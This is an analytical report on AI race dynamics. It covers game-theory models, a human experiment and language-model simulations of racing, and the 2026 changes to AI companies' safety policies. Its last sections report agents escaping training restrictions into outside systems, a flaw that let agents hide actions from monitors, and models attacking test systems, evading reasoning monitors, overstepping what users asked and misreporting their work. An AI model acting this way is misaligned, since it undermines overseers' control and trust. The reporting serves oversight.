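In Armstrong's model, the leader becomes safer as its lead grows, since it can use part of the lead for precautions and still win. In this model, a large lead can keep the leader racing, because it can reach a safe, shared pace only by giving up its whole lead. By the same formulas, with a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader at the threshold will wait for its rival if it is less than about 0.29 ahead. If its lead is larger, it will race forever, because waiting would take too long and give up too much of its advantage.

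Which model fits better depends on what safety requires. A company with a four-month lead can spend a month on extra testing and stay ahead, so Armstrong's result is the better guide for that kind of precaution. If the company has to wait for safety research that nobody has done yet, it may lose its lead before the research is finished.

### What hidden progress changes

In the model so far, firms see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a deployment lag, L, during which a firm's new capability is hidden from its rival and produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains an undetected lead of (1 − g) × L. Its rival starts racing when it finds out, but can't close the gap.

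Keep the numbers from the example and assume a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold. Cheating is then worth

0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L)

With a lag of 0.5, cheating yields 0.395, slightly less than the 0.40 from pacing, so neither firm cheats. With a lag of 1, cheating yields 0.410, and pacing breaks down. The two yields are equal at a lag of about 0.61. These units of time are abstract, so we can't tell whether the 42 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement would be a short or long lag.

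The lag affects whether pacing is possible only when the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing, and above the upper one, pacing is possible at any lag. However short the lag is, both firms may still race, so openness permits pacing but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

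Information about rivals makes the race more dangerous for Armstrong's teams but can make it safer for these two firms, mainly because the firms can also use it to catch each other cheating. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use it only to judge how much risk they need to take. The firms can change speed at any time, so the fear of being caught deters them from cheating.

The race in Armstrong's model also ends, after which it is too late to respond, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms compete indefinitely. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the AI industry of 2026, in which companies release new systems every few weeks and watch one another closely. But a company that expects its next system to decide the race is in much the same position as one of Armstrong's teams, since a rival's response would come too late to matter.

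Faster detection does not always help, even when firms can respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops developing can never restart. The danger comes only from further development, so it ends when both firms stop, and they keep the profits from what they have already built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition can't push them past the point where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. If they find out too slowly, both may keep developing until disaster is certain.

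In the next version of the model, each firm doubts whether its rival is rational enough ever to stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes, but if it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, both outcomes are possible, and somewhat faster detection can make things worse because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. This destroys the equilibrium in which both stop at once, though even faster detection restores it.

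### Prizes and shared danger among three companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much competition speeds up a race between three companies. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making its models more capable. One company wins a commercial prize, and each company's chance of winning is higher the earlier it reaches the end. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three hope to earn.

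If each company decides for itself, it puts 50% of its computing power into this research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint earnings, research gets 0.06% of computing power, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. This rule nearly halts the research, and progress continues only because, in the model, computing power is assumed to double every six months. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, research would get 7.7% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

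These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they are inputs to the model. He also assumed the 50% share and set the strength of the competition for the prize so that the companies would choose it. The 69 months and the 6% are results, but they depend on further assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

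Companies in the model go faster than the common rule for two reasons. They want the prize, and each ignores the danger that its speed creates for the other two. To compare the two reasons, Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) for a company to accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing company demands about 33 times as much:

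0.083 ≈ 0.0025 (later profits) + 0.005 (danger to others) + 0.075 (prize)

Gan also removes each reason separately:

| Does arriving early help win the prize? | Does each company count the danger to the others? | Share of computing power for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 50% | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 3.1% | 33% |
| No | No | 0.33% | 12% |
| No | Yes | 0.06% | 6% |

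Removing the competition for the prize first lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12%, which is 91% of the total fall from 75% to 6%. If the companies already count the danger to others, removing the competition lowers the chance from 33% to 6%, which is only 39% of the total fall. The order matters because competing for the prize and discounting the danger to others reinforce each other. A company that counts only a third of the harm from its speed gives three times as much relative weight to what it gains from speed, including better odds of winning the prize.

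The prize accounts for 65% of the fall, averaged over the two orders. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the prize accounts for only 44% on average. Gan's conclusion that the prize is the main cause of racing therefore depends on the danger being very high. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no strength of competition would make the companies choose the assumed 50% share. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those answers aren't specifically about a period of development at full speed.

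One company acting alone would achieve only about a quarter of the benefit of a rule that binds everyone. If it adopted the common rule's share and the others remained free to choose, they would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%.

More spending on safety is also less effective than it looks. If every company had to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. The companies would offset part of the gain by racing harder. The same safety spending combined with a common rule on speed would bring the chance down to about 4%. (Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House Accord, which doesn't limit speed, to do little to slow the race.)

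If companies published every research finding immediately, the effect on speed would be the same as under the common rule. No company could get ahead, and each one's research would advance all of them and expose all of them to the resulting danger. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which Gan's model doesn't include.

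### The number of companies

Competition gets fiercer in Gan's scenario as more companies join. Two companies put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four put in 95%, which is everything not reserved for safety, and face an 81% chance. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each additional company adds its own hazard, the companies may each slow down a little, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

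Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion when the total resources that firms divide between speed and safety are fixed. Splitting those resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, which increases both the pace and the risk. They also find that firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. This can be rational for a firm that can't stop its rivals and would be even worse off if one of them won.

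Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical number. Mergers can help in some versions of the model. It's harder to draw conclusions about particular companies. The companies in Gan's model are identical, for instance, so his results don't show how much a trailing company such as Meta adds to the pressure on the three leaders.

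### Whether racing is rational

People who want their country to race usually argue that it has no good alternative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this view but set out the four claims behind it:

- General AI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security depends on who that is.
- A rival is already racing, or soon will be.

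Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He thought any arms-control agreement would be very unstable because of the temptation to break it and win the race. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AGI. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them and still retaliate if attacked, but he says it is too late to start building an AGI once a rival has switched on a working one.

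Supporters of moving faster also argue that it would bring benefits such as cures for diseases sooner. They add that safety researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control such models, and could also use them as research assistants. In that case, slowing down would slow safety research as well.

The formal models largely rule out this last argument by assumption. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises at the same speed however slowly the firms develop, and in Gan's baseline, safety knowledge grows by the same amount every month. If safety depends on having more capable models, a delay is worth less than these models suggest. In Gan's scenario, if safety knowledge stopped growing, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule wouldn't slow development.

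The case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, two countries each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that these payoffs leave out the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. Suppose winning with a controllable AI is worth 10, losing to one is worth −10, and a loss of control is worth −90 to everyone. Each country has an even chance of winning if both build, and nothing changes if neither does.

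| What the country and its rival do | Payoff if the chance of losing control is 5% | Payoff if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only the country builds | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is still better if the rival builds (−18 against −26), but worse if the rival refrains (−10 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a rabbit if they expect the other to give up. An agreement to refrain can hold without punishments, because neither side wants to break it as long as it trusts the other to keep it.

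If W is the value of winning and D is the loss from a disaster, the game changes when the chance of losing control exceeds W / (W + D). This threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash claims that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%, but according to the essay, the threshold is that high only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. One reader replied that some people may see it that way, for example if they expect a powerful AI to save them from dying of old age.

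A stag hunt can still end in a race. Each side has to believe that the other will hold back, and the confidence it needs follows from the same payoffs. If q is the chance of losing control, refraining is the better choice only if the rival will refrain with a probability of more than

(1 − q) × W / (q × D)

The required confidence is 44% when q is 20%, and 90% when q is 11%, barely above the crossover. Ash's worry about secret development is therefore serious even if he is wrong about the 50%, because a country that can't check on its rival may never be 90% sure. Disagreement about the danger is also a problem. If one country puts the chance of losing control at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will build regardless, and the second does better by building too.

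The size of the prize matters as much as the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would let a country dominate the others completely. If winning were worth 1 instead of 10, the crossover in the example would fall from 10% to about 1.1%, and far more people would conclude that refraining could work. People who think a lead of a few months would be decisive therefore have a stronger reason to race than people who see the same danger but expect rivals to catch up.

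In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, partly because each country's behaviour influences the other's. They judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", while the Trump administration has declared that it intends to win. If they are right about China, the fourth claim in the case for racing isn't true yet, but an American race could make it true by giving China a reason to join in.

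## What people and AI models do in simulated races

In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and theory alone can't predict what real people will expect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and had each pair play the roles of two companies racing for technological supremacy.

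In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

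The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race:

chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none and kept their earnings from each round.

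Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give these average earnings for players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the best reply is to match the rival's strategy, which makes the choice between these two fixed strategies, Safe and Unsafe, a stag hunt.

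### The predictions that failed

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions, including that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe almost equally often, 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60% (p = 1 after a correction for multiple comparisons). The margin of error is about six percentage points either way, or somewhat more because paired players influence each other. The experiment could have missed a small effect of risk, but probably not a large one.

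They also expected people's general attitude to risk to matter. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This choice did not significantly predict how often they chose Unsafe in the race.

People chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time, when the maximum risk was only 10%. Simple comparisons with the other two groups are statistically significant (p = 0.027 and p = 0.016). But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the first results, and it was a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum risk and 43% of the group with a 90% maximum risk. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and the pairing of players.

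### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on.

The clearest pattern is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest model the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.607, or about 1.8. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time after an Unsafe move by the rival. (This figure is for a player who chose Safe in the previous round of a roughly even race.)

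The link is weaker (odds ratio 1.3, p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout. Part of the pattern may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from players responding to each other's moves. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading the coefficients as causal, because each move depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

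The evidence for the "falling behind" in the title is much weaker. Here is how each extra step of lead changes the log-odds of choosing Unsafe. A negative number means that leaders chose Unsafe less often and followers chose it more often.

| Regression | Change per step ahead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | +0.106 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Simple, with first-round choice | +0.065 | Above 0.1 |
| With interactions | −0.238 | 0.113 |
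| With interactions and first-round choice | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Preregistered type | −0.286 | 0.064 |

Only one of the five results is significant at the usual 5% level, and barely so. The two simple regressions have the opposite sign. The negative numbers apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the −0.296 becomes +0.170, so a leader was, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

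A real effect of falling behind on risk-taking could be hidden in these data. Unsafe moves are faster, so people who like choosing Unsafe tend to end up in the lead, which makes leaders look more risk-prone than being ahead would make them. An experimenter could avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen players a head start. Falling behind may plausibly cause risk-taking, but this experiment does not establish that it does, so "drives" in the paper's title is too strong.

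The experiment also cannot show that competition itself makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, but they did not vary that pressure.

### What the four-strategy model adds

Some earlier models of this kind of race had only two strategies, Always Safe and Always Unsafe, as in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022). Fernández Domingos and Han add two that respond to the rival. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move. Conditionally Antisocial Safe also copies the rival's previous move, but starts with Unsafe.

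They simulate a population of players who sometimes switch to a strategy that earns more. The chance that one player copies another is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in earnings))

The number β sets how strongly earnings influence a player's choice of strategy. If another strategy earns 20 units more, a player is almost certain to copy it when β is 2, but has a 55% chance of copying it when β is 0.01. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random.

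In the model, Always Safe is vulnerable to an opponent who plays Unsafe just once. When a Conditionally Antisocial Safe player meets an Always Safe player in a nine-round race, one Unsafe move at the start puts the Conditionally Antisocial Safe player half a step ahead, and both then choose Safe until the end. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the winner has only a 10% chance of a setback and earns 99.4 units on average, compared with 59 for a player who sticks to Safe and ties.

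In the model, a player can also earn more by losing on purpose. Against an Always Unsafe rival, a Conditionally Safe player falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, but earns 16.6 units over nine rounds with no risk of a setback. Choosing Unsafe from the start would earn an average of 6.8 units if the maximum risk is 90%, but 27.2 if it is 60%. This helps explain why Conditionally Safe is the only equilibrium at 90%, while the two strategies that start with Unsafe are the equilibria at 10% and 60%.

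When earnings matter a lot in the model, its predictions are quite different from how people behaved. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues rebuilt the model in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) and report that it predicts Unsafe choices 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of the time at the three risk levels. People actually chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. To get close to these figures, Fernández Domingos and Han had to lower β to 0.01 and make random switching more common. But if all switching were random, the model would predict 50% at every risk level, so a fit with this much noise is weak support for the strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the strategies after seeing how people had played. The model is more useful for explaining the game's incentives than as evidence of how people think.

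### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues had seven language models each play the two-player game against itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5.4 nano was close at 54%, but GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe only 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. Three Gemini models (3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite) ranged from 73% to 83%. The GPT and Gemini models are small, cheap versions, and none of the seven was among the strongest models of late 2026.

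The models also responded differently to risk. These are the shares of Unsafe choices for people and for the five models with published figures at each level:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People (from round 2) | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
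| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, almost always choosing Unsafe at the lowest risk (10%) and almost never at the highest (90%). Two identical players should agree to do the same, because both choosing Unsafe earns slightly more than both choosing Safe at 10% and far less at 90%. The model's choices don't establish that it worked this out.

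The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. For GPT-5 nano, the distance between the players was a much better predictor than the rival's previous move.

People also varied far more from one another than runs of the same model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play, people's races appeared in all 11, while Claude Opus 5's appeared in only two. Some of this difference is expected, because 60 runs of one model are more like one person playing 60 times than like 60 different people.

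In a separate test, Pham and colleagues described the executive in charge of each company as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's apparent attitude to risk in this game may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the model.

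It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The stronger models may do much better, but their choices alone don't show whether they kept track of the race.

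### Races with more than two players

Pham and colleagues ran races with three to five players using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16.2% of the time with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. GPT-5.4 nano chose it between 83.7% and 87.0% of the time. Neither model became steadily riskier as the number of players grew.

This is weak evidence against the theoretical result that more competitors make a race more dangerous. Each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, and the payoffs changed with the number of players. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 unit a round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 in a five-player race. The three- to five-player races also had no matching two-player version, so GPT-5.4 nano's jump from 54% to 84% may be unrelated to the extra rival.

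When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 33.1% of the time in last place and 19.7% in the lead, which fits the idea that players take more risks when they fall behind. When the prompt described the executive as a risk-taker, the model chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63.2%) than in last place (50.2%). Pham and colleagues think this probably happened because Unsafe moves had put the riskier players in the lead.

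Pham and colleagues acknowledge that all these results are exploratory. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that behavioural experiments with AI agents often lack the safeguards of ordinary model testing, such as a set of questions held back for a final check. The results are a good reason not to use language models in place of people in simulated races, but they don't reliably show how any particular model would behave in other settings.

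### What carries over to companies

The experiment differs most from a real AI race in who bears the risk. In the experiment, a setback hurts only the player who has it, and a player can avoid all risk by losing. A catastrophe caused by AI could harm everyone, including companies that had stayed out of the race, as the economist Wioletta Dziuda points out in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. If players in the experiment shared the risk, losing would no longer be safe, but they might also be more careful for each other's sake. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

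The stakes were also tiny. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could win another £2 in the race. Someone who risks a £2 prize might be far more cautious with a company, or less cautious if the prize were worth billions. The races lasted fewer than ten rounds on average, so participants had little time to build trust or a reputation.

Each participant also decided alone, without a board, safety staff, customers or a regulator. The experiment left out the chance, included in the model by Cimpeanu and colleagues, that unsafe developers are found out and lose that round's income. Teesside University, which leads the project behind the experiment, also planned to study penalties, rewards and safety agreements. These still need to be tested with real people, so the experiment can't show which of them would work.

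Of these results, the tendency to match a rival's behaviour is the most likely to apply to real companies. Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma have often found the same copying, so it doesn't depend on this particular game. If executives behave this way, one company's risk-taking or restraint could spread to others. But participants in this game saw their rival's choice and exact level of risk after every round. Companies can see when a rival releases a model, but they seldom know which safety tests it skipped, so they may match its speed without knowing how careful it was.

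## What companies have done under competitive pressure

Players in the simulated race tended to copy their rival's last move. It is harder to tell whether real companies do the same, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without a particular competitor. Four kinds of evidence help show whether competition caused a decision: what the rival did and when, the company's stated reason, other possible causes, and what happened next.

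A rival's move can explain a company's decision only if it came early enough to influence it. A company's stated reason is more convincing when it doesn't make the company look good, so an admission that it loosened a rule because of competitors is more credible than a claim that it slowed down for safety. Later events show whether the decision lasted and whether the company lost much by it.

### Shorter tests and looser promises

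In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Competition probably contributed to the shorter tests, but the evidence for that is mainly the word of anonymous insiders. The timing is consistent with their account. Google took the lead on the ECI on 31 March, and OpenAI regained it on 16 April by releasing o3, one of the models in question. But OpenAI had announced o3 the previous December, so Google's lead can at most have hurried the last stage of the release. Automated tests also take less time, and evaluators can be short of time even when no public release is imminent, as some of those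 who tested Claude Mythos Preview were.

The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It argued that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to stay more protective than the other developer.

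Here the company itself named competitors as a reason to relax its safeguards. The conditions do restrain developers, but only weakly if all of them adopt the same clause. Suppose every developer starts with safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and one careless company releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 4. The others could then drop to just above 4 and still be more protective than the careless one.

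There is no sign that OpenAI used the clause for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship model. OpenAI's two main statements on the model's safeguards, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), describe stricter requirements and don't cite a rival's behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by then, so the clause may not survive.

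Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for the model it was building. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models.

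Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that competition weakened a safeguard. Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason, which was embarrassing for a company that had made its name on safety. It also cited the difficulty of proving whether a model is dangerous and the lack of government action, but if unclear tests had been its only concern, it could have rewritten the tests and kept the pledge.

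The new policy closely resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. The policy also makes a safety commitment depend on how the lead is measured. Anthropic was tied with OpenAI on the ECI in late November 2026. By that measure it had no significant lead, so the policy would not have required it to pause even if its safeguards had been inadequate. The policy might have required a pause in that case if the lead had been measured by revenue, where Anthropic was ahead.

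### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work after incidents in which AI agents in testing or training got past their restrictions and reached outside systems, some of which they broke into. The two companies had no agreement with each other to pause.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Training resumed under stricter controls |
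| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Training resumed without internet access |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

OpenAI gave two reasons for the August pause. One was the first of these incidents, which happened in July and involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other was early evidence that Astra might cross the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over its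 hacking ability.

The pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI had also made clear by 10 August that it would eventually release Astra.

OpenAI's leaders described the slowdown in stronger terms. Chief executive Sam Altman told TIME on 18 August that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum", according to Forkast. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI restarted the largest run ten days later and released Astra six days after that.

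In between, OpenAI published evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had set traps for the models by giving them extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of forbidden cyber requests designed to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for Sol. These were OpenAI's own tests, and a model that recognises a trap may behave better than it would elsewhere. Still, the results are some evidence that OpenAI spent the weeks of delay on the work it said it was doing.

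The new security failed on 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, when a configuration error let a research model in training reach the internet. OpenAI paused again. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July incident OpenAI had cut most of its training systems' outside connections but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. OpenAI later had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found weaknesses in almost all of those services.

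OpenAI evidently ended the August pause before its training systems were secure. Pressure to release Astra could explain this, but OpenAI may also not have known about the flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some were previously unknown, and OpenAI can't be blamed for not fixing those. However, it could have run the same large attack exercise in August. Nothing public shows whether it considered doing so and decided it would take too long.

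The second pause ended after 11 days with a new rule that OpenAI's most capable models would have no internet access during training. OpenAI calls this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and says it will keep the rule until it has adequate safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

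### What the pauses cost

The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, OpenAI would have lost about one point by making no progress on those days. The uncertainty in a single model's score is several times as large. The pauses themselves probably cost OpenAI less than that, because other research continued, although holding back the largest run for longer will have added to the loss. By late November, OpenAI's best released model was level with Anthropic's.

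The permanent safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI's expanded monitoring checks what a model is doing while it works, and pages staff if the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. The company estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could therefore do about 17% less of the monitored work (1 − 1/1.2), a loss of about two months' work over a year. The estimate doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing, but it suggests that the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much a company has given up for safety.

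*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions three other explanations that cynics might offer for the slowdown: the leading companies wanted to keep competitors out, to slow their spending before selling shares to the public, or to hide a shortage of computing power.

A shortage of computing power is hard to rule out, because a company that stops training can use the chips to serve customers. But OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power to attack its own defences, which would be odd if a shortage were the main problem. It also claimed that Astra came from its largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public-listing explanation is also weak, because neither pause lasted long enough to save much money. The incidents remain the most likely main cause,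 because they came shortly before each pause and the repairs addressed the weaknesses they had exposed.

### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been expected in October according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

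This decision left OpenAI without a product during what Bloomberg calls a heated battle for business customers, so it is better evidence of restraint than a training pause that customers never notice. But the restraint was limited. An outside tester compared GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol in November, so OpenAI seems to have withheld only the larger of the two 6.1 models. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks past the expected date for a new Astra, depending on when in October the withheld one would have been released.

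It is less clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the problems. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new models, which found them similar to GPT-6 Astra in most tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend) but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This is close to the second of the two faults for which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. But the report compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 could be much better than GPT-6.1 and still be worse than GPT-6.

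The evidence conflicts on whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its authority. It scored 37.6% on the alignment part of GDPx, four times the previous best, partly because it asks permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks. But thezvi found that it often did more than users had asked for, and called it "pretty misaligned". OpenAI reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI also reported that it showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, which makes good results on the other tests harder to trust.

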